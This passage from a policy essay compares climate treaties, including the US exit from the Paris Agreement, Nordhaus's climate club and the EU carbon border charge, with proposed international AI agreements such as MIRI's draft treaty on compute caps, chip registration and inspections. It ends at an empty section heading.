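No other country has so far followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* confirmed in January 2026 that the United States was the only country to have left, and The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump. In June 2026 China, the European Union and Canada hosted climate talks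 in Brussels. China's environment minister said at the talks that the absence of some countries would not slow the process, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

The ten-state example in the first section, where each state gains by stopping its payments whatever the others do, would suggest more exits than this. Other states have probably stayed because the Paris Agreement requires so little. A government that wants to do less can submit a weaker plan, which causes less diplomatic trouble than leaving. The absence of other exits is therefore weak evidence that the remaining members are trying hard.

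The Trump administration cancelled $4 billion that the United States had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and gave up the country's seat on the fund's board. According to Vasilopoulos, in *United States Moves to Withdraw from UN Climate Treaty*, the country had paid in about $2 billion over the previous decade, roughly a third of what it had promised. The United States has also stopped paying its share of the UN climate secretariat's core budget, about 22%. The businessman Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover that gap, but they could hardly replace US climate aid.

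The United States breached the convention in 2025 by failing to report its emissions while it was still a party. It faced no penalty. Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get close to the official carbon dioxide figures using American energy data. Other gases, and the effects of farming and forests, are much harder to estimate, and even the carbon dioxide estimates depend on the government continuing to publish its energy data.

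The effect on other parties' targets is the hardest to judge. Climate Action Tracker estimates that the American withdrawal will add 0.1°C to global warming, but that warming comes from American policy, which would have changed with or without a formal exit. The latest round of national plans was late and mostly weak, as the previous section described, and nobody has shown how much of that is due to the United States. China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions in September 2025, eight months after the American notice, though the target was modest. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks slower countries could use a long American absence as an excuse. He also suspects that the talks may go better without Trump's negotiators, who would only have obstructed them, though the talks in Antalya failed with the Americans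 absent.

### Duties that remain outside the treaties

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 also covers states outside the climate treaties. The court found that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law, requires every state to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with other states in protecting it. A state outside the treaties can meet these duties by working with the parties much as a member would. If it does not, it bears the burden of showing that its policies comply. A state that breaches these duties must stop, and may owe compensation if a claimant can prove that the breach caused the claimant's losses.

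So the United States cannot end all its climate duties by withdrawing from the treaties, but the remaining duties would be hard to enforce. It ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, so another country could sue it there only with its consent or under some other treaty. The advisory opinion deprives a government that has decided to leave of a legal argument, but creates no consequences that the government would notice.

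### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal for adding such a cost comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could impose through a tax or tradable permits. Members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. A country that left would start paying the tariff.

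Nordhaus first considers what countries would do alone. If an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy bears about $2.50 of it and has reason to set its own carbon price no higher than that. In a world of ten equal countries, the average price would therefore be 10% of the efficient one. He estimates that it would be about 12% given countries' actual sizes.

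Voluntary coalitions do little better. Each new member raises the carbon price that all members should charge, which widens the gap between that price and the one a member would choose alone. Once the gap is large enough, a member does better by leaving and benefiting from the others' emissions cuts. In the simplest version of his model, with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

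A tariff falls on the free-rider, whereas ending the agreement would punish everyone. A small tariff can also benefit the country that imposes it, because a large buyer can push down the price that foreign sellers receive. Members would therefore have a reason to carry out a threat to impose one.

Nordhaus tested this in a model with 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. He used it to find a set of members that no group of regions would want to change. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. The coalition also collapsed every time he started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff.

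| Carbon price per tonne | Predicted membership | Cut in emissions if all join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | All or most regions, even at very low tariffs | 9% |
| $25 | Nine of 15 regions at a 1% tariff, all at about 2–3% | 18% |
| $50 | About three at 2%, 13 at 6% | 36% |
| $100 | Not all regions, even at 10% | 72% |

The club has the most trouble attracting members when it requires the largest emission cuts. In the model, a member's costs rise with roughly the square of its emission cut, so raising the carbon price from $25 to $100 multiplies those costs by about sixteen, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same.

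The model's figures for the United States show how the incentives work. They are in billions of 2011 dollars a year and assume a $25 carbon price, a 4% tariff and a club that already includes the other rich countries.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
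| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without tariffs, staying out is worth $8.2 billion more than joining. With them, joining is worth $44.1 billion more.

### Retaliation and fairness

The United States would gain $36.7 billion of that $44.1 billion by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid it. If retaliation wiped out the $36.7 billion, the advantage of joining would fall to $7.4 billion. If it cost the United States more than another $7.4 billion, the country would again be better off staying out.

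The United States has already shown how a large country outside a climate agreement can pressure the countries inside it. In 2025 it threatened governments with tariffs and the loss of visa rights if they backed a plan by the International Maritime Organization to cut emissions from shipping, and the organization postponed the plan. The United States also raised tariffs on most of its trading partners by 10% or more that year, which makes a legal ban on retaliation look even less likely than it did in 2015.

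The model also assumes that governments maximise national income and have no ideology. When every other region is in the club, a 2% tariff costs the United States about $10 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of its economy at the time. An administration that regards climate policy as a threat to sovereignty could accept that loss. The tariff might work better on exporters, who would lobby against leaving no matter which party was in power.

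The fairness objection is at least as serious. When the rich countries form the club, those tariff gains come at the expense of poorer ones. A single carbon price also doesn't reflect how much each country has contributed to climate change. The United States is responsible for nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). South Africa, which relies heavily on coal, loses in many versions of the club. It joins in only 45% of the versions with a tariff, while the European Union joins in 83%. Nordhaus accepts that very poor countries should be exempt, and presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal. He also warns that the club should go ahead only if the climate benefits are worth the danger to world trade.

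Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes a second tier of countries that would avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In his model, this would cut emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination. But the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the United States has just left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

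### The EU's border charge and the Montreal Protocol

No government has adopted Nordhaus's tariff. The G7 countries used his name for the idea when they set up the Climate Club in 2022, but they did not include the penalty. The nearest working examples are the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

| | Nordhaus's club | EU border charge | Montreal Protocol |
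|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Uniform tariff | Charge on emissions from making the goods | Ban on trade |
| Goods covered | All imports | A few heavy industrial products and electricity | Ozone-depleting chemicals and some products containing them |
| How a country avoids it | Join and charge the agreed carbon price | Charge a similar carbon price at home, or make cleaner goods | Join, or prove that it complies anyway |

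The EU charge has applied since 1 January 2026 to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, at a price tied to the EU carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge covers a small share of emissions at first and will cover all of them by 2034, as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own producers.

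The EU's carbon border charge is mainly meant to stop European factories from losing business to competitors that pay nothing for their emissions. It does not depend on treaty membership, so leaving the Paris Agreement did not expose American steel to any extra charge. Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to get countries to join climate agreements, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity.

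He may have been slightly too pessimistic. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law to create one. Both countries had other reasons, but a government that prices carbon at home collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. Retaliation has been mild so far. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and the EU promised the United States more flexibility in how it applies the rules.

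The Montreal Protocol is the stronger precedent. It bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and every country has joined. A country that stayed out would have lost access to most of the refrigerant market, and a factory could not profit by moving there.

But the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol were easier to give up than fossil fuels. A few companies made most of them, substitutes were becoming available, and the United States expected to gain from phasing them out even if no other country did. Financial help, as well as the ban, induced countries to join. China and India held out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

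## AI treaty proposals modelled on nuclear inspections

The most detailed AI treaty proposal on the nuclear model is a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian research organisation whose leaders expect AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. The draft would cap the computing power that developers may use to train AI, put almost all AI chips under inspection, and let members attack data centres to stop a violator. It fixes several faults of the NPT, but it gives the United States and China a veto over every inspection of a suspected site, including sites on their own territory.

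### From OpenAI's proposal to the 2026 versions

OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 was only a few paragraphs long. Altman and his colleagues wanted an international authority to inspect AI projects above some level of capability or computing power, require audits, and test compliance with safety standards. They did not say who would vote on a violation or what would happen to a country that refused inspection.

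In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says the inspectors would need enough access to the supply chain for computing hardware to know where the biggest data centres are. They could then check that no chips were going missing and that nobody was smuggling out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, on a thumb drive. They could also audit the AI systems themselves. Unlike stolen plutonium, copied weights leave no shortfall in the accounts, because the original stays in place.

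In 2024, Akash Wasil asked in Lawfare whether an "IAEA for AI" was desirable, and cautioned that the IAEA serves an important function but has limitations.

By 2026 many governments wanted some global arrangement for AI, though few asked for nuclear-style inspectors. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter that recommends aviation as a better model, reports that almost two thirds of leaders raised AI in their September speeches at the UN General Assembly. Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention. Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had backed a "global standards body" over the summer. A standards body would write rules for careful developers, whereas an IAEA for AI would also look for governments that break them.

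In November, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) took a position closer to inspection. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit.

### A cap on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It roughly indicates how capable the model will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases MIRI's draft agreement on limits to training compute.

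| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Anything above 10^22 FLOP that is not banned | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it first |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |

The cap would prohibit training runs as large as some already completed, as well as larger ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it.

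The NPT has no such cap. It lets a member enrich uranium to any level as long as the material is declared and stays in peaceful use, so Iran's enrichment to 60% did not by itself break the treaty. A numerical limit would have closed that gap, as the 2015 deal did for a while.

A fixed compute cap would close the gap in AI only as long as the same amount of compute produced roughly the same capability. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would produce a model that takes 81 times as much compute today. The draft treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The cut lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

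### Finding and counting the chips

Each member would have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the operator destroyed it under supervision.

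These rules address two failures of the nuclear regime, one of which was that North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect nearly five years late. The draft sets a far shorter deadline, but as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, missing it carries no automatic penalty, so a determined government could still stall.

The other failure was that inspectors missed Iraq's network of undeclared plants. Whether the draft would expose the AI equivalent, a hidden cluster, depends on the cluster's size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a cluster with more H100s would need proportionally less time.

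| H100s in the cluster | Could governments find it? | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without declaration | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps not | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

The second column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues. A government with 1,000 hidden chips could break the cap in less than half a month, while the IAEA allows itself a month to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium. A training run just over the cap would produce something like a 2025 model, so the breach is less serious than it sounds. A run a hundred times larger would give inspectors about three years to find the same cluster, which is longer than they took to find anything wrong in North Korea. Better algorithms would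 shorten that time.

The limit on further training has a bigger loophole. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, could reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many are free to download. Somebody could train one of these past the limit using only chips that need not be declared. Scher and colleagues suggest that the chip limit might have to fall to eight, but that would only lengthen the time needed from ten weeks to five months.

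### Which IAEA tools work in a data centre

Krawec's study, the source of the hardware inventory idea mentioned earlier, covers 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She asks of each tool how hard it would be to build for AI, whether it needs several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She works through three in detail:

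- She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check them. Independent researchers could build one for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without anyone's permission.
- She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some governments tell the IAEA about trade in uranium ore concentrate that they have no duty to report. AI companies could likewise publish incidents, known misuse and the results of safety tests, but only if they were willing.
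- An itemised inventory of each data centre's hardware gets a low rating, because it needs an authority that can compel companies to submit one.

The ratings are almost the reverse of the tools' importance in nuclear safeguards, which rely mainly on material accounts and use public information as a supplement. MIRI's chip register is a version of the inventory that Krawec rates lowest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they propose building up to the agreement in stages.

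If governments did create such an authority, some nuclear methods would transfer well and others hardly at all.

| IAEA method | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised list of nuclear material | List of chips with serial numbers | Misses undeclared chips |
| Cameras and seals | The same | Cannot show what a chip is computing |
| Testing whether samples fit the declared history | Rerunning a declared job to see if the result matches | Inspectors need the code and data |
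| Satellite pictures | Satellite pictures, power use and heat | Small sites do not stand out |
| Environmental sampling | None | Computing leaves no residue |

Chips are easier to count than uranium, which sticks to pipes and which operators must weigh and sample. Their use is harder to monitor. Stored nuclear material should sit idle, so a camera and an intact seal are good evidence that nobody has tampered with it. They don't reveal whether a chip is being misused, because chips are meant to be running and a permitted job looks the same as a banned one from outside the rack.

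The draft therefore adds measurements of power, heat and network traffic. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow cables. Rerunning a declared job to check it resembles the test inspectors used to catch North Korea.

Remote monitoring is routine in nuclear safeguards. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Monitoring AI chips remotely would require a more ambitious mechanism, built into the chip, that reports what the chip is doing and that a capable government cannot defeat. Scher and colleagues expect this to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

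If inspectors could not verify how chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off. The NPT has no such rule. When the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium in June 2025, Iran did not have to give up anything. But the shutdown rule would help only while inspectors remained on site to confirm that the chips were off.

The draft's monitoring is also based on the assumption that training a new model is the dangerous step. Scher and colleagues thought members could safely keep running the AI models of August 2025, because those models were not obviously able to do much AI research. This assumption is becoming less reliable. Regroup Playbook reports that in 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. If existing models can speed up research, inspectors have to examine what each one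 is working on, which is much more intrusive.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a site it suspected, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. These inspections would be limited to 20 per country per year.

The 24-hour deadline for access appears to be a response to the Iraqi convoy that left by the back gate. It is also much better than the 24 days in the Iran deal, since a government could hardly remove thousands of servers in a day. But it could stop a training run and erase the records in minutes, so inspectors might find undeclared chips without learning what they had been used for.

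The voting rule would do more damage than the deadline. Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself or an ally. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors. In the nuclear system, the Security Council veto protected North Korea only after the IAEA Board had found it in non-compliance by majority vote, whereas MIRI's draft allows a veto before anyone has established the facts.

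MIRI could have used a different rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders, has a council of 15 governments approve inspections by majority vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these inspections, makes them harder to block. Any member can demand an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

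Scher and colleagues want a small council because no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and neither would accept an agreement that ignored its interests. In place of a vote, each power would use its intelligence services to run its own verification, and the technical body would pass on everything it learned. That may be the most that Washington and Beijing would sign, but challenge inspections would then mainly constrain other countries. The two powers could also amend the agreement without other members' consent, and by default they alone would fund the inspectorate. Relying on them for funding is unwise, since the United States has already stopped paying its share of the UN climate secretariat's budget.

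The provisions on whistleblowers are more promising. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation, void any contract that forbade reporting, and offer asylum to the informant's family. The NPT has nothing similar, even though a defector led to the exposure of Iraq's crash programme. A secret AI project would need skilled staff, and some of them might report it because they were frightened of what they were building.

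### Limits on research

The NPT does little to control knowledge, such as the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on ways to make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

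Without this clause, the others would soon fail. If the compute needed for training fell by a factor of three each year, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters to keep the same level of control, and the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

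To enforce it, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

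But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The clause would probably stop most open publication and commercial research, the source of most progress so far. It is the part of the draft least likely to stop a government that intends to cheat, because secret AI research might not need a factory, as Khan's work did.

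### Countries that stay outside

India, Pakistan and Israel could build nuclear weapons without breaking the NPT because they had never joined. MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, is meant to restrain non-members too. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could use force against a non-member that tried to build superintelligence. Non-members would have no legal duty to comply, since a treaty cannot bind a country that has not signed it, so the draft relies on the threat of these measures.

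Denying countries AI chips has a better chance of working than nuclear export controls had. Iraq extracted uranium from its own phosphate and North Korea probably mined its own uranium, but neither could have made an advanced AI chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The main exception is China, which has a growing chip industry of its own, and this is another reason the agreement needs China as a member.

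Taiwan cannot easily join a treaty that China leads. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement similar to the one Taiwan has with the IAEA and the United States, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT.

India, a hold-out from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, won an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008 after American pressure persuaded all the group's members to agree. Under the proposed AI treaty, a hold-out seeking an exemption would need the agreement of both the United States and China, since each would have a veto. The two rarely want to favour the same country, so their rivalry might prevent exemptions better than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's large membership did, unless each agreed to exempt a friend of the other.

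The draft lets non-members rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. This is a sensible incentive because a country that rents its computing gets much of the benefit of AI without having a data centre to misuse. The NPT's promise of peaceful technology, by contrast, could leave a country with its own enrichment plant.

### Leaving the agreement

The exit clause in MIRI's proposed treaty repeats the NPT's wording on "supreme interests" but extends the notice period from three months to twelve. During that year, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them. Other rules prepare for a departure. Transfers of chip-making equipment between members need American and Chinese consent, and the council may limit how many chips the world produces each year, so that no country can build up a stock and then leave.

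The aim is to stop other countries from doing what North Korea did when it left the NPT and kept its reactor and reprocessing plant. The preparations would help, but the handover of chips probably would not. North Korea expelled inspectors two weeks before it announced its withdrawal, and a government prepared to do that would also keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, and give North Korea as their example.

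Finke proposes a looser commitment, with a five-year term and a right to leave on four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre, so a country that started building when it gave notice would not finish much before it was free to leave. Four months is plausible for a fast builder. Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

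North Korea's case shows a weakness in this calculation. It built its plants before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a member of an AI treaty could likewise have large, permitted data centres before it left. It would only need to change what its chips were running, which takes far less than four months. Construction time is the right measure for a country with few chips, but other countries would not be worried about such a country.

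The five-year term is also risky. The NPT began with a term of 25 years, after which its members made it permanent. If they had instead had to renew it every five years from 1995, by the consensus their review conferences require, it might have lapsed in 2005. New START lapsed although neither side had withdrawn. An AI agreement needs regular revision, but MIRI's proposed treaty would be permanent, with adjustable limits and a review every three years, so it could be revised without putting the whole agreement up for renewal.

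Finke would drop the exit clause if no country capable of building the restricted AI remained outside the treaty. The idea is attractive because members would then have no outside rival to respond to. The NPT's record cannot show whether it works, because the NPT never met this condition. Israel was outside from the start, and France and China did not join until 1992. Dropping the clause is also hard to reconcile with Finke's own argument that a state with no way out is more likely to cheat. And better algorithms could enable another country to build the restricted AI within a few years, when members would no longer have the right to leave.

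### What would follow a violation

Even when inspectors do their job well, governments may disagree about how to respond. After the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, governments disagreed over bombing, sanctions and when to refer the case to the Security Council.

MIRI's draft has a faster procedure. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The United States and China could do all this to a third country in a week or two, but the council could take none of these steps against either of them without the violator's own vote.

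The penalty has to be severe enough to deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage. A government would not be tempted to cheat if it agreed with Scher and colleagues that everybody loses a race to superintelligence. In the first section's model, raising the yearly gain from hidden cheating, T, from 12 to 100 cuts the longest detection delay that still deters cheating from 1.9 years to about ten weeks. With T still at 100, a much harsher punishment, with P at −10 instead of 1, would raise that limit to about 14 months.

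The proposals offer four kinds of punishment.

| Response | Who must act after a violation | Most useful against | Nuclear record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Security Council, or willing governments | Countries that depend on those imposing them | Helped bring Iran to a deal, did not stop North Korea |
| Chip denial | Governments of the supplier countries | Countries without a chip industry | Slowed some programmes, but India won an exemption |
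| Shared control of hardware | One government, or none | Any member | Never tried |
| Force | One government | Militarily weaker countries | Destroyed Iran's known plants, lost track of its uranium |

Sanctions alone would probably be too slow. The Security Council took thirteen years to impose them on North Korea, and a large training run takes months. Chip denial is better at preventing a programme than at stopping one, because a violator keeps the chips it already has. Those chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, however, so denial would weaken a hold-out more surely than the loss of foreign uranium weakened India.

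Scher and colleagues list several optional forms of shared control. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down. New chips could need a licence that several governments must keep renewing. Or members could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize a centre if its owner left the agreement.

Like snapback in the Iran deal, the licence makes a veto help enforcement instead of blocking it. It would also be open to abuse, because a country that was keeping to its limits, as Iran was in 2018, could lose its data centres after a new president took office in another country and changed its policy. A licence is safer than a permanent switch because governments can renew one they wrongly let lapse. Neither is ready to use, since the secure chips they depend on do not exist yet.

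The draft treats force as a last resort but lets a single member resort to sabotage, seizure or military attack on "credible evidence". The council reviews the action afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a member whose data centres had been attacked might break that promise, and non-members would not be bound by it.

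Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly, because violators should know what to expect and written conditions may prevent misuse. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but the attackers lost track of the most dangerous material in those strikes. The AI equivalent of that material would be a trained model, which its owner could have copied elsewhere before the attack.

Using force would also undermine the chip register. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in a few declared places, where they are easier to disable. But a government that expected the register to become a target list would have good reason to leave some chips off it. Iran already complains that inspection serves its attackers.

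The United States and China could hardly use the threat of bombing each other's data centres, since doing so would risk nuclear war. They would need some form of shared control, or each would have to rely on the other's fear that the whole agreement would collapse.

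## AI pledges modelled on the Paris Agreement

Advocates of a Paris-style agreement on AI want much less from governments than MIRI's draft treaty would require. Each government would write its own commitments, report on them and strengthen them over time, without inspectors or penalties. No such treaty exists, but companies and governments have made several similar voluntary AI pledges since 2023. Most of the companies that promised to publish safety policies did so, though some later weakened them. Governments have agreed on little that outsiders could check.

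### What advocates would borrow

The proposals draw on five features of the climate treaties.

| Climate treaties | AI version |
|---|---|
| A general convention in 1992, with details in later agreements | A framework convention, with later protocols on subjects such as safety testing |
| National plans that each government writes for itself | National AI commitments that each government chooses |
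| Public reports that other governments discuss | Peer review of how governments carry out their commitments |
| A new, stronger plan every five years | Duties that come in by phases |
| Flexibility and money for poorer countries | Lighter duties and technical help |

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* attributes the Paris Agreement's near-universal membership to letting states set their own targets. A paper on the National University of Singapore's law website, *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, argues that imposing goals on states does not increase participation, but that leaving them entirely free does not produce results. It therefore proposes combining voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, with separate arrangements for different uses of AI. Separate arrangements make sense because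 a government's rules on medical AI reveal little about what its army is doing with AI.

Harvard International Review acknowledges weaknesses in the Paris Agreement, including that governments hesitate to criticise one another for fear of drawing attention to their own shortfalls. It also notes that most experts who compare AI with climate change want a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rather than a treaty.

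Scientific assessment is the part of the climate model that is furthest along for AI. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. But a scientific panel requires no government to give anything up, so governments' support for one is poor evidence that they would accept limits.

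### The case for starting wide

A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe three kinds of clause that such a treaty normally contains. The first states the treaty's objectives, the second sets broad commitments that bind members even while they remain vague, and the third creates a secretariat and a regular conference to negotiate the details.

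Their main argument for using one on AI is political. If current trends continue, they expect two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might sign one on the safety of AI models, with light limits that protect their lead. China might lead a coalition of poorer countries into another that emphasizes sharing AI's benefits. Both groups could probably sign a vague text that covered safety and benefits. Its conference would then give every member a seat at later negotiations, which would matter to governments that fear others will write the rules without them.

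Uncertainty about the technology is another reason to wait before settling the details. Regulators know least about a technology when it is new and easiest to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed treaty written in haste could lock in a mistake for decades, since large treaties are hard to amend. A framework also sets only a minimum, so ambitious governments may adopt stricter rules at home.

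### Do weak terms become permanent?

Villalobos and Maas also acknowledge the objection that some governments will treat the minimum in their proposal as a maximum, and that the protocols may take years. Their figures for earlier treaties vary widely. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and so should expect the protocols to be difficult too.

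| Convention | Later agreement | Time between entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 over an eleven-year wait, and a compute threshold proposed at the start would be useless by the end.

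Early terms can also outlast the conditions that justified them. The 1992 climate convention gave heavier duties to a list of industrialised countries. South Korea and Saudi Arabia have never been on the list, though both are now richer than several countries that are. The Kyoto Protocol then used nearly the same list to decide who had emissions caps, which helped keep the United States out. An AI agreement that gave lighter duties to a named list of poorer states could have the same problems. Duties based on how much computing power a country hosts would adjust as that capacity changed, and would still leave most poor countries with few obligations.

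The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty with weak terms can be strengthened later. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and three years later they agreed to phase them out completely. Members can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers if two-thirds vote to do so, including majorities of both rich and poor members. The new limits then bind everyone without further ratification. Substitutes for the chemicals also helped. The climate talks have no comparable voting rule, and at COP31 a few objectors could block a decision. Before signing an AI convention, members should therefore agree on a rule for tightening it, because those who prefer weak terms will have no reason to accept one later.

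Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention that would set detailed duties wherever governments already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The convention would list some protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set deadlines, and members could add others as new problems appeared. An international body would start verifying compliance immediately. Members could also make access to their markets depend on meeting safety standards, a milder version of Nordhaus's climate club.

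These improvements are sensible, but they assume more agreement than exists. Villalobos and Maas suggest that governments could already ban some highly advanced systems, such as those capable of long-range planning. The UN resolutions they cite endorse AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", terms that every government can define as it likes. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

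### The Seoul commitments

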